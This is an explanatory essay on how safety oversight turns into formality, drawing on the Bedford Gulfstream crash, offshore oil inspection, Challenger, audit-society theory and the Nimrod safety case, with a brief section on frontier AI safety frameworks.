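# When safety oversight becomes a formality: audits, safety cases and review boards, from aviation to frontier AI

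## When does a safety check become a ceremony?

Safety oversight means having somebody check that a dangerous activity is safe, in addition to the care taken by the people who carry it out. Airlines, nuclear plants, abattoirs and, lately, companies that build artificial intelligence all have it. An oversight body is any person, team or institution with that job, inside or outside the organisation, such as a chief pilot, an in-house safety office, a government inspectorate or a committee of a company's board. On most days such a body finds little because little is wrong, so a check that would catch a serious danger can look the same as one that would miss it.

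On May 31, 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet tried to take off from Bedford, Massachusetts, with its gust lock on. The lock holds a parked aircraft's control surfaces still so that wind cannot damage them. With it on, the pilots could not raise the nose. The jet ran off the end of the runway into a ravine and burned, and seven people died. The checklist required the pilots to move the controls through their full travel before takeoff, which would have revealed the lock. Using the aircraft's data recorder, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the crew had not done a complete check before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs (*Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff*, 2015).

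The operator, a company with one aircraft and three employees, had sound procedures on paper. Its manual required crews to complete every checklist, and a letter from the owners threatened dismissal for ignoring procedures. The chief pilot, who was responsible for enforcing these rules, was one of the two men in the cockpit. The company passed outside audits against an industry code in 2010 and 2012. The 2012 auditor watched no flights because the company had none during the visit. The NTSB thought that even observing from the cockpit might not have revealed the full extent of the crew's habit. The data on the aircraft's recorder would have shown it, but the company had no programme for reading that data.

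In ceremonial oversight, people complete the procedures, but the result does not depend on whether the thing they check is safe. The 2012 audit is a good example, because the company would have passed whether or not its crew tested their controls. A ceremonial check can still give the right answer, since most aircraft are safe most of the time. A check can also be ceremonial on one question and sound on another. The auditor did confirm that the company had proper checklists, and would presumably have noticed if it had none. The accounting scholar Michael Power described an "audit society" in which people take comfort from the checking itself, which may explain why they keep paying for checks like this.

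Working oversight can find a serious danger and changes what people do once it is found. An inspection can find the danger without changing anything. Hugh Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance* describes an abattoir in South Wales where an independent inspector arrived unannounced in 1994 and scored the hygiene at 11 out of 100. Anything below 66 was unacceptable, and no British abattoir had ever scored lower than 11. A recommendation to close the abattoir was sent up the chain of command, but the place stayed open. The same inspector returned in April 2005 and found much the same problems. That September, an E. coli outbreak from its meat infected 157 people, most of them schoolchildren, and killed one. The inspection is hard to fault, but either nobody had stop power (the authority to delay, restrict or forbid an activity until somebody resolves a safety concern) or nobody was willing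 to use it.

### Audits, safety cases and certification

In an audit, someone who did not do the work checks it against stated criteria and reports an opinion. The criteria matter as much as the auditor. In the Bedford case, the industry code did not specify how crews should run a checklist, for instance by having one pilot read each item aloud and the other answer. An auditor who followed the code therefore had no reason to ask how crews did this.

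A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The organisation that runs the system is responsible for making the argument, and a regulator may then judge whether it holds. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a clear trail from claims, through arguments, to evidence (*The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases*, 2022). Suppose a plant relies on two safety systems. The claim might be that no single fire can disable both, and the argument that they stand far enough apart. The evidence would then be measurements and an analysis of how fire spreads through that building. One fault the regulator has found in practice is that the writers of a safety case assume the separation early on and later treat it as fact, though nobody has substantiated it.

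The same guide criticises a "good news culture" in which expert judgement nearly always favours the plant. It advises assuming that something is unsafe until it is proved safe. Writers who assume safety from the start can produce a long, orderly document that misses the danger, as happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006 with 14 men aboard.

Auditing a safety case does not necessarily fix this. The Office for Nuclear Regulation reprints the testimony of Major Holden, a former British railway inspector, who said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" when they should have been looking at what happened on the ground. He blamed this partly on some auditors' lack of skill, and partly on a belief that the whole job was to test compliance with an already accepted safety case. He said people seldom asked whether the case itself was any good.

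Certification is a regulator's formal finding that a design meets the rules, and its value also depends on the evidence behind it. The Gulfstream had an interlock meant to stop the throttle levers at 6 degrees while the gust lock was on, so that a crew who forgot the lock could not pick up speed. Gulfstream showed compliance through a review of engineering drawings, without a functional test. After the crash, investigators tested nine aircraft in service and found that the levers moved to between 18 and 24 degrees. The NTSB concluded that a working interlock would most likely have prevented the accident. It faulted both the manufacturer and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had missed the defect. Delegated certification relies even more on the manufacturer, because its employees make official findings on the regulator's behalf, as Boeing's engineers did for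 the FAA on the 737 MAX.

### Fraud, capture and incapacity

A safety check can fail for reasons other than ceremony. The checker may be lying (fraud), serving the company under inspection (capture), or lacking the skill or access to do the job (incapacity). The Minerals Management Service, which inspected offshore oil platforms for the US government until a reorganisation in 2010, illustrates the differences because investigators looked into it for all of these problems.

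A confidential source alleged fraud, saying that oil company staff filled in the inspection forms in pencil and government inspectors then inked over the pencil and handed the forms in. Investigators went through 556 files and found a small number that mixed pencil and ink, but could not tell whether anyone had falsified them, according to the Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Island Operating Company, et. al* (2010). A lead inspector said there was an innocent explanation, because inspectors often worked in pencil and routinely signed for one another. The allegation remains unproven, and it may be impossible to prove from the files, because a falsified form can look the same as an honest one.

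The evidence of capture is stronger. Inspectors at the Lake Charles office in Louisiana had accepted meals and places at shooting contests from the companies they inspected, and two of them went to a college football game with an industry manager. Their district manager said of the inspectors and the oil men, "They've been with these people since they were kids." One inspector wrote to an oil company employee that he took gifts only from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway". He later denied ever trading his duties for a gift, which may be true, since friendship would have been enough to keep him from writing them up.

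The report also describes another inspector, who recorded 16 violations in 47 inspections of platforms run by one company, then none in four inspections while he was negotiating for a job there. He should not have been doing those four inspections, but they are too few to show that he was lenient. At his earlier rate, he would have recorded no violations in four inspections nearly one time in five, and more often if the violations had come in clusters.

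A safety check can also become a ceremony because inspectors lack the means to do it properly, even without dishonesty or personal ties. *A New Horizon* (2010), from the same inspector general's office, counted 55 inspectors for more than 3,000 production facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. They had very little formal training, and some said that nobody had given them a copy of the regulations. Some operators stopped work until the inspector left, so the inspector never saw the operations that most needed checking. The investigators described the staff as dedicated people who wanted to do the job properly.

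It is useful to distinguish these failures because they have different remedies. Prosecutors can deal with fraud, rules on gifts and job moves can reduce capture, and money and training can relieve incapacity. Ceremony can survive all of these remedies. Nothing suggests that the auditor at Bedford was dishonest, captured or badly trained, and an honest, independent and well-trained auditor who applied the same code in a week without flights would have passed the company too. In practice the failures often occur together. An inspector with 55 platforms to cover has a strong incentive to rely on a friendly operator's account of itself, and a form whose contents nobody uses is easy to fake.

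### Normalization of deviance

Normalization of deviance is the process by which anomalies come to seem acceptable when they recur without causing a disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. In the years before, hot gas had eroded rubber seals in shuttle boosters, but the shuttles had still returned safely. Safety checks are meant to interrupt this process, but lapses in the checks themselves can come to seem acceptable in the same way.

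Vaughan went looking for misconduct because the official report on the accident had led her to expect "amoral, calculating managers", she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. In the archives she found an agency that had a clear decision-making procedure and consistently followed it. Part of that procedure was the Flight Readiness Review, a formal, four-tier examination of every engineering risk before a launch. The review was open to all and deliberately adversarial, close to what a reformer would design, but its upper tiers depended on the project engineers for their information. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that once those engineers had judged the erosion safe to fly, their conclusion travelled up the hierarchy and became the basis for the next assessment, so the review "ratified" the pattern it might have reversed. People who had followed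 every rule believed they had done everything possible for safety.

The same agency did stop flights for a cracked fuel duct, an obvious threat. Its reviews failed on an ambiguous problem that had not yet hurt anybody, the kind for which an organisation most needs a review. Vaughan's account leaves some questions about blame open. Before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying below 53°F, and their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. It was 36°F at liftoff. Vaughan answers that the engineers did not have enough data to persuade anyone. A less charitable reader will object that the engineers should not have had to prove the launch was unsafe.

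NASA's other safety bodies could not help. According to Vaughan, the in-house safety organisation depended on NASA for its money and authority and could not run its own tests, while an outside panel was independent but inspected too rarely. After Challenger, a presidential commission told NASA to set up a safety office with direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA set up the office without that authority, and safety staff at the separate space centres were still funded by the activities they oversaw. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, because of a piece of insulating foam. Foam had been coming loose for years on flights that returned safely.

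The Bedford pilots seem to have gone through a small version of the same thing. The NTSB calls it procedural drift, in which people who perform a check for years without seeing it catch anything come to value it less and begin to skip it. This explanation is an inference, since the pilots could not be asked, but other crews skipped the check too. *Bad Habits* (Werfelman, 2016) reports an industry study of 143,756 business flights from 2013 to 2015, in which about 18% of crews did not complete the control check. Two pilots who fly almost exclusively with each other, as these two did, can settle into their own way of doing things. Large airlines have some protection against this because their pilots keep flying with new colleagues and so have to do things the standard way.

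### Oversight of frontier AI

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have acquired a similar set of checks within a few years. The main document is usually a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A typical framework sets thresholds, such as a model's being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and commits the developer to evaluations, or tests of what a model can do, before release and often during training. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer is supposed to strengthen its safeguards and protect the model better against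 theft, and nine of the twelve policies include conditions for holding back a release. Some developers also write risk reports, which assess the catastrophic risk posed by their models, and some let outside reviewers examine them. A committee of the company's board may monitor whether staff follow the framework. Governments have begun to add their own rules. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and a European Union code of practice commits the companies that sign it to defining measurable tiers of risk.

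## Why do organisations keep checks that find nothing?

Organisations mostly keep checks that never find anything, and often add more, even though these checks take time and money. Sociologists and accounting scholars have offered several explanations, which are easier to compare using a single invented case.

At a hypothetical warehouse that stores industrial solvents, a safety manager and six supervisors hold a monthly hazard review. They answer 40 written questions, such as whether the ventilation has a maintenance schedule and whether somebody has signed it, and send the form to head office. In three years the review has never led anyone to stop a job. None of the questions is about what happens at night, when workers switch off a fan because it blows cold air onto the packing benches, letting solvent vapour build up until morning.

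### Checking the system instead of the work

Michael Power set out his explanation in a 1994 pamphlet, *The Audit Explosion*, and a 1997 book, *The Audit Society*. He was writing mainly about Britain, where governments since the 1980s had handed public services to semi-independent bodies but still wanted central control. People were demanding accounts of far more activity than anybody could watch. Ministry officials cannot sit in on every lesson or operation, and might not understand what they saw.

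Auditors deal with this by checking the organisation's own system of control, which Power called the "control of control". They ask whether a hospital has a procedure for reviewing deaths and whether the paperwork shows that staff follow it. This is much cheaper than judging the medicine, and it is reasonable if the procedure works. But most of the auditor's evidence that it works comes from documents the hospital produced. In the warehouse, head office checks that twelve forms arrive each year, and each form records that a maintenance schedule exists, so head office is two documents removed from the fan.

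The organisation then changes to become easier to audit. Managers choose objectives they can count, and staff learn to leave evidence of what they did. Power thought the audit could decouple from the work, so that a few specialists keep the auditors supplied with documents while everybody else carries on as before. Or it could colonise the work, so that people start to do whatever the audit measures. Suppose head office began to count the hazards each warehouse reported. If the review were decoupled, the safety manager would put together a respectable list at her desk. If it colonised the work, supervisors would spend their shifts hunting for loose floor mats, and in either case the fan would stay off at night.

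Power argued that when an audit misses something, the usual result is more auditing. The public tends to expect auditors to catch fraud and warn of collapse, but auditors promise much less. In a 1994 essay, also called "The Audit Society", he described this gap as a "political resource". Auditors collect fees that match the high expectations, and regulators can point to assurance that the audits do not supply. Since nobody has settled what a good audit would have achieved, people respond to a scandal by asking who did the audit badly. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after it failed to detect the fraud at Enron, an American energy company. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act that followed gave auditors more work by requiring more checking of companies' internal controls.

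More auditing after a failure can be sensible, just as it is sensible to replace a failed smoke alarm with a better one. Power's argument applies when the additional check misses the same problems as the old one. If the warehouse burned down and head office made its other warehouses hold the same review every fortnight, the reviews would be twice as frequent but would still show only that the warehouses had maintenance schedules.

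### Myth and ceremony

Power's account begins with outsiders who demand checks. An older theory explains why an organisation would adopt them even if they did nothing for its work. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many of their departments and procedures to look legitimate. They used the word "myth" for a shared belief that some structure is the proper means to an end, when people hold that belief without checking whether the structure works. The belief may be true. Once the law, the professions and public opinion all treat a safety department as proper, a company without one looks negligent and may face higher insurance premiums and legal liability. A building without no-smoking signs looks negligent in the same way, whether or not anybody would enforce them.

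The company then has to apply general rules to its particular work. Following them to the letter would sometimes get in the way, and a close inspection would show how badly they fit. If the company refused the rules, or openly admitted that they do not match the work, it would lose the legitimacy it wanted. It could promise reform, but that would make its present arrangements look bad. Meyer and Rowan think that most organisations settle on decoupling, in which managers leave the rules in place but delegate the work to professionals they do not watch. Managers also keep the goals vague ("Hospitals treat, not cure, patients," Meyer and Rowan write) and collect little data on results. Everyone assumes that everyone else is competent and acting in good faith.

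An inspection violates that assumption, so on this theory organisations keep inspections few and ceremonial. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often cooperate, accepting credentials at face value because that is a more stable arrangement than policing. Meyer and Rowan add that the US government usually evaluated the social programmes it only partly controlled, but not those it ran itself.

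The theory fits best where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but it is harder to show that a high-school graduate is defective. Safety is also hard to judge, since a warehouse may have avoided fire because it is safe or only by luck, so we would expect safety departments to be especially prone to ceremony. This is an extrapolation, because Meyer and Rowan wrote only a few lines about safety, and their article offers illustrations and hypotheses more than tests.

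Decoupling can happen without anybody being cynical. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. The companies faced identical pressures, yet they separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local staff responded without coordination across the firm, the response was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. Somebody reading the forms at head office could not tell whether the warehouse's safety manager knows that her form misses the night shift or has never thought about it.

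### When everyone follows the procedure

Meyer and Rowan mostly had in mind organisations that say one thing and do another. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this policy–practice decoupling, and argue that a second kind, means–ends decoupling, has become more common and more consequential. In this second kind, people carry out the policy, but it has little connection with its purpose.

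The gap would be between policy and practice if the supervisors skipped the monthly meeting and filled in the form from memory, and between means and ends if they met every month and answered all 40 questions honestly. A surprise visit on the first Monday would reveal only the first gap. Both appeared at Bedford, the first in the pilots' skipped checks and the second in the audit.

Bromley and Powell trace the change to growing pressure for accountability and transparency, which pushes organisations to match their practices to their policies. Organisations then try to monitor activities even when it is unclear how those activities affect results. Their internal structures become more complex, they keep reforming themselves, and they often divert resources from their core goals. The constant reform makes sense, because when nobody can tell whether the hazard review prevents fires, no result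 will ever show that the current form is good enough, and there is always a case for a new one.

Closing the first gap can widen the second. A head office that suspected its supervisors of skipping the meeting could demand photographs, signatures and standard wording. Supplying these would leave the supervisors less time and freedom to raise anything outside the 40 questions. Research can also be limited to the first gap. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024), a paper on corporate social responsibility, urges researchers to move on from whether companies carry out such activities to what they do for society and the environment.

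### When courts accept the form

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how judges treat such procedures. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but gave employers little detail on how to comply. Employers set up anti-discrimination offices, written policies and grievance procedures, and personnel specialists spread the idea that these were what the law required. Some of these protected employees, while others were largely symbolic. Judges increasingly took their existence as evidence that an employer had behaved fairly. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", because the meaning of the law came to depend on the practices of the employers it regulated. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), she and her colleagues examined 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that this deference had grown over time.

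Suppose a packer at the warehouse falls ill from the vapour and sues. The company's lawyer produces 36 completed hazard reviews. If the judge accepts them as proof of reasonable care, other companies will learn that they should hold monthly reviews, and their lawyers will probably advise them to copy this one. The review would then be useful to the company whether or not it found any hazards.

Edelman's evidence comes from discrimination cases, and a safety regulator with engineers on its staff may be harder to satisfy than a judge. But she and her colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when they had to rule on things they could not observe, and safety regulators often have to do the same.

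In this account, the judges are sincere. Theories of decoupling usually assume the same of policymakers, but *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) questions that assumption. If a regulator mainly wants to look active, the warehouse's forms give both the regulator and the company what they want. Neither would then welcome evidence that the review misses hazards.

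### Safety work and the safety of work

Drew Rae and David Provan, two safety researchers in Australia, are less suspicious of everybody's motives. *Safety Work versus the Safety of Work* (2019) distinguishes safety work, which is what people do in the name of safety, from the safety of work, which is how well workers are actually protected from harm. Safety work can make a job safer, as when somebody fits a guard to a machine. It also lets colleagues show one another that they care about safety, reassures outsiders, and maintains the company's internal system of rules and records.

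A safety manager can therefore defend the monthly review honestly. The supervisors take it seriously, the insurer likes it and the files are in order. She may even be right that the company could not do without the review and the files, but she would be wrong to treat them as evidence about the vapour. The mistake is easy to make because she sees the meeting and the files every month, but is asleep when the fan is switched off.

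### Would the warehouse welcome more inspection?

Meyer and Rowan expect organisations to keep inspection to a minimum, whereas Power expects them to end up with more and more of it. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2019) tries to explain why staff would go along with this. He starts from the audit trail, the chain of records that lets somebody trace a summary figure back to individual entries. He calls these entries primary traces, such as ticks on a checklist or answers to a questionnaire, and the organisation adds them up into reports, scores and rankings.

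At first, staff produce records of their work because they must, and regard them as a crude picture of it. As the routine takes up more of their time, they stop trying to get rid of the records and try to improve them. Eventually they treat the records as the facts about their work and start keeping them for other purposes too. Power gives the example, which he calls stylised but not entirely fictional, of a university researcher who gets a grateful email from a chief executive. When her university has to report on the "impact" of its research, she reluctantly submits the email as evidence. Her case study gets the top score, the dean congratulates her, and she is soon advising colleagues on how to collect such emails.

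The process should go faster where people make records often, where they fear blame, and where compliance staff have influence. After Sarbanes-Oxley, companies and their advisers documented their internal controls in far more detail than the law required. The process should go more slowly where the records have little to do with people's existing work, and Power expects box-ticking there. The warehouse supervisors might complain about the hazard review in the first year, enjoy coming top of head office's ranking in the second, and propose ten more questions in the third.

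The two predictions can both be right, depending on whether inspectors check records or the work itself. The same supervisors who welcomed a longer form might be much less keen on an inspector visiting at three in the morning. An organisation can add checks on its records while keeping inspectors away from its work, and outsiders will think it has a great deal of oversight.

The theories also differ on what would get rid of the review. If courts and insurers stopped giving companies credit for it, Edelman's argument and Meyer and Rowan's both suggest that it would gradually disappear, or that the company would replace it with whatever courts and insurers credited next. On Rae and Provan's view, it might survive because the supervisors have their own uses for it. Power's model also suggests it might survive, because by the third year the supervisors believe in the scores. Stricter enforcement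 would help if supervisors were skipping the meeting, but it would not fix a form that left out the night shift.

### Is there an audit society at all?

Power declined to define auditing in his 1994 essay because he thought the idea mattered more than what auditors did. Maltby (2007), in *There is no such thing as an audit society*, complained that this let anything called an audit count as evidence. Her example was a personal trainer who sold a "training audit" of his customers' muscles. Without a definition, it is hard to say what would show that audits had not taken over.

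She also thought his history was thin. Power treated the audit of company accounts as the model for all other audits, but the English Exchequer was already conducting audits in the twelfth century. In the mid-nineteenth century, the cotton companies of Oldham used ordinary shareholders as auditors. Local newspapers published the audited accounts, and investors relied heavily on them. These auditors had their own money at stake, which may be why nobody seems to have considered the audits a ritual. Even auditors paid by the company can report bad news, as Ernst & Young did in 1997 when it reported lethal dangers to Nike workers in Vietnam.

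Maltby's objection about evidence is more damaging. She cites a study of public management in eight countries by Christopher Hood and colleagues, who found that the role of audit had declined rather than increased. They called Power's thesis "a textbook case of selection on the dependent variable", meaning he had drawn his cases from places where the effect appeared. She notes that by 2003 Power himself had conceded that the evidence of harm was not conclusive.

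She thinks the thesis is popular because doctors, academics and civil servants resent scrutiny, and she hears in their complaints "a stifled chorus of fury at being made accountable". She is probably partly right, but an angry expert can still be right that a form is bad. The packers in the warehouse have no professional status to defend, and they would be better off if reviewers noticed the fan.

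Humphrey and Owen (2000), in *Debating the 'Power' of Audit*, had been more sympathetic. They discussed why auditing had grown, what counts as an audit and how auditing relates to performance measurement, and they looked for a more positive role for it than Power had allowed. The relation to measurement matters for the idea of colonisation, because a ranking of warehouses by hazards reported could distort the supervisors' work without any auditor being involved. Some of what Power blames on audits may therefore be caused by targets. Power replied in the same journal that year with *The Audit Society: Second Thoughts*, in which he reconsidered the book but kept its main claim.

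In a later retrospective, *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power lists three weaknesses that critics had found: the focus on Britain, the selection of cases, and the lack of any mechanism to explain why the effects persist. He offers the audit-trail model as an answer. The model explains how record-keeping spreads, but it cannot show how often this happens or how often it does harm. Finding that out would require choosing organisations to study before knowing how they turned out. This limitation matters less when judging a particular oversight body, because the mechanism can operate in a single organisation whether or not it is widespread in society.

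Digital records may complicate this explanation. Power (2022), in *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?*, sees the boundaries between accounting, security and surveillance blurring, and thinks the audit society thesis may need adjusting. A sensor on the warehouse fan would log every shutdown without anyone filling in a form. But someone would still have to read the log, and at Bedford nobody read the aircraft's recorder until after the crash.

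### In defence of ritual

That recorder also illustrates the simplest argument for keeping records that nobody is using, which is that investigators may need them later. They can trace a result back to the entries behind it, though how much this helps depends on how the entries were made. The flight recorder registered the movement of the controls whether or not the pilots reported it, but the US offshore inspectors' forms came from people describing their own work and could not show whether anyone had cheated. Power similarly argues that an entry in an audit trail is never simply what happened, because somebody has redescribed it to suit the purpose of the record. Still, after a fire, investigators could learn from the 36 hazard reviews who had attended, what they had discussed, and that nobody had asked about the nights.

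Ceremony can also affect the people who take part in it. Meyer and Rowan write that the confidence it produces is "in no way fraudulent". People who have publicly committed themselves to a procedure often work informally to make things turn out well. A supervisor who has just told six colleagues that the ventilation is fine has a reason to make sure it is. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupled organisations are more or less effective overall, and allow that they may do better in the long run.

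A routine can also keep people's attention on a danger that rarely occurs. Nobody at the warehouse has seen a solvent fire, so the day's deliveries will usually seem more pressing, but a fixed meeting still puts fire on the agenda. Power suggests that pilots accept their checklists because pilots normally design them and the items fit the way they already work. The Bedford crew had a checklist like that and still skipped the item that mattered, so a good fit doesn't guarantee that a crew will complete every check. Whether checklists reduce harm in practice has to be measured.

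In his later work, Power gives auditing some credit. A value such as safety has no effect on an organisation until somebody turns it into tasks, though any such task may end up replacing the value. He accepts that companies turned Sarbanes-Oxley into a box-checking exercise, but thinks it eventually led the public to see internal controls as worth having. The hazard review could do the same for ventilation if it left time to discuss it. At present the 40 questions take up the whole hour, and a supervisor who wants to mention the fan has to wait for any other business.

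## How did a safety case pass the Nimrod as safe?

The safety case for the Nimrod, a British maritime patrol aircraft, listed the danger that later destroyed one of the fleet as hazard H73, unlike the form at the invented warehouse, which never asked about the fan. Three organisations were involved in the safety case over four years, and by the end H73 was rated "Tolerable".

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230 was supporting troops over Helmand province in Afghanistan and had just refuelled in the air. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who investigated the loss for the government, described what followed in a speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013). Within 90 seconds of finishing the refuelling, the crew had a fire warning from the bomb bay and a smoke warning from another compartment. Within another minute the aircraft lost pressure. The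 camera operator reported flames behind the starboard engines, and the pilots turned for Kandahar. Six minutes after the first fire warning, the crew of a Harrier saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people aboard died. They had no chance of controlling the fire, because it was in a part of the lower fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

### Fuel beside a hot duct

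The Nimrod entered service in 1969. Its cross-feed duct carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down in flight and restart them. According to the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Risk management*, the duct ran through the bottom of a bay next to the No. 7 fuel tank, close to a tangle of fuel pipes and where leaking fuel could pool. *DesCert* (2022), a report on certifying software that uses the crash as an example, says the air inside was at about 470°C and the insulation was frayed or inadequate in places.

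This arrangement developed over 20 years. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. In about 1979, British Aerospace added a branch to feed a cooling pack, which put more hot pipe in the bay. In about 1989, British Aerospace made air-to-air refuelling a permanent feature, which created another way for fuel to escape. Haddon-Cave considered all three design flaws. He wrote that good engineers would hardly ever put an exposed source of ignition beside a potential source of fuel unless they treated the area as a fire zone and protected it accordingly.

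Nobody knows for certain where the fuel came from. Enemy forces near the crash site cut the investigation short, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. Haddon-Cave thought the most likely source was an overflow during refuelling, and the next most likely a leaking pipe coupling, while a coroner reached a different conclusion. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, said the cause "will never finally be determined", as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Haddon-Cave had no doubt, however, that the hot duct lit the fuel. The uncertainty about the leak does little to excuse the safety case, because its writers only needed to notice that fuel could reach the duct, which it could do in several ways.

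They also had a warning in November 2004, while they were still at work, when the branch duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Martin Anderson, who worked for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, writes in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* that the Ministry of Defence treated such incidents as one-offs. Nobody considered what the rupture meant for the rest of the fleet or for the safety case. Fuel leaks dated back to the 1970s, and nobody was tracking whether they were becoming more common. Haddon-Cave described the leaks using Vaughan's phrase, "the normalization of deviance".

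### What happened to H73

The ministry made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had begun in April 2001, lasted until March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to Haddon-Cave's report, as quoted by Pennington. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod project team, which managed support for the fleet, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes the failings of all three.

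BAE Systems was responsible for identifying and assessing the hazards. It left 40% of them "Open", or unresolved, and 30% "Unclassified". The groups overlapped, and H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct, was in both. For many of the open hazards, the company only vaguely recommended further work. At handover meetings in 2004, its representatives gave the impression that they had finished the task, and Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* quotes him as writing that one of BAE's managers was "prepared to see the customer be given a deliberately misleading impression".

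This was closer to deceit than to formality, but it depended on the customer not paying attention. Haddon-Cave also blamed the customer's project team for not reading BAE's reports carefully, which implies that a careful reader would have found the gaps. The team had delegated the task to a relatively junior person without enough supervision, and it signed off the work.

QinetiQ should have caught what the project team missed. But it had never clarified its role, and the project team had never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case, although the team's own safety plan called for this kind of care. QinetiQ sent somebody inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting, where its representatives asked no intelligent questions. It later signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports, so its approval was a formality that did not depend on what they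 contained.

H73 was still open, so the project team had to settle it in the third phase. The team rated it "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that George Baber, the RAF officer who led the team, told the inquest they had graded an explosion in the bay "improbable". He said they should have graded it higher, which would have led to further action. Engineers usually rank a hazard by combining its severity and likelihood. A fire in flight that nobody can reach is about as severe as a hazard gets, so the "Tolerable" rating must have depended almost entirely on the "improbable" grade. FlightGlobal reported that the RAF's own Board of Inquiry had already criticised an "overly optimistic" treatment of hazards.

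The air and ground crews at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, were the people most likely to have disputed that word. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that they took no part in writing the safety case and that very few of them knew it existed.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case drawn up with proper skill, care and attention would have prevented the crash. Competent people would almost certainly have identified the danger, because BAE had already written it down and the engineering principle is basic. It is a little less certain that the ministry would have acted on it, because that would have meant finding money and taking aircraft out of service during two wars, and the ministry had ignored other warnings about the fleet.

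### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave thought that nearly everybody involved had undermined the whole process by assuming that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. If an aircraft is already safe, its safety case is a formality, and it makes sense to give it to a junior employee and sign it without reading it.

The belief that the aircraft was safe also affected how people did the work. Haddon-Cave called the exercise archaeological, because the people doing it dug up old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for ways it might be unsafe. To someone who already believes that, a missing assessment looks like a gap in the filing, whereas an engineer who thought the aircraft might be dangerous would have seen the blank beside H73 as an urgent problem.

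Thirty years without a fire of this kind is some evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it seems. A fleet that has such a fire once every 20 years on average still has a better than one in five chance of going 30 years without one. Much of the Nimrod's record also dated from before the permanent refuelling equipment was fitted. That equipment was only about 15 years old when the project team rated H73, and at the same rate of fires, the chance of a clean record over 15 years is nearly even. The aircraft were also ageing, and the RAF had begun to use them more heavily, in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

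According to Haddon-Cave, people assumed that the safety system must be sound because it was so elaborate, and that they could relax once they had given the safety case to the aircraft's manufacturer. The manufacturer knew the design best, but it was being asked to find fault with its own work, some of it 30 years old, and its predecessors had built in the fault in question.

### Cuts, and who was to blame

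The project team had a lot else to do. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's report, describes how the government's Strategic Defence Review of 1998 set off years of savings and reorganisation. The organisation that supported military equipment had to cut its costs by 20% in five years. A former senior RAF officer told Haddon-Cave that people had once got ahead by attending to airworthiness, but by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget". Baber said he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a tier of senior officers above him. Haddon-Cave accepted that this pressure went some way to explaining the failures of Baber and his colleague Michael Eagles, but did not think it excused them.

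"Tolerable" was probably an attractive rating for H73, because a more serious one would have meant expensive work on an aircraft that was always close to retirement. The ministry had planned to retire this version of the Nimrod in 2006, but kept it flying because its replacement, the MRA4, was late.

A team from the RAF's Inspectorate of Flight Safety warned in July 1998 that the Nimrod force was trying to keep up its old level of flying with far fewer people and fewer serviceable aircraft. Notes of a meeting that September describe the concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". The inspectorate and full airworthiness audits both disappeared in the reorganisations that followed.

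Critics of Haddon-Cave say he dated the decline at least ten years too late. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)* traces it to an RAF supply policy of 1987, and says he had evidence of this but left it out. A companion page, *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, argues that he blamed the wrong officers. He criticised General Sir Sam Cowan, who had to find the 20% savings, but praised Sir Michael Alcock, the RAF's chief engineer in the early 1990s. According to the critics, three consecutive 28% cuts to the direct airworthiness budget fell in Alcock's time. If each cut applied to what the previous one had left, little more than a third of the budget would have remained.

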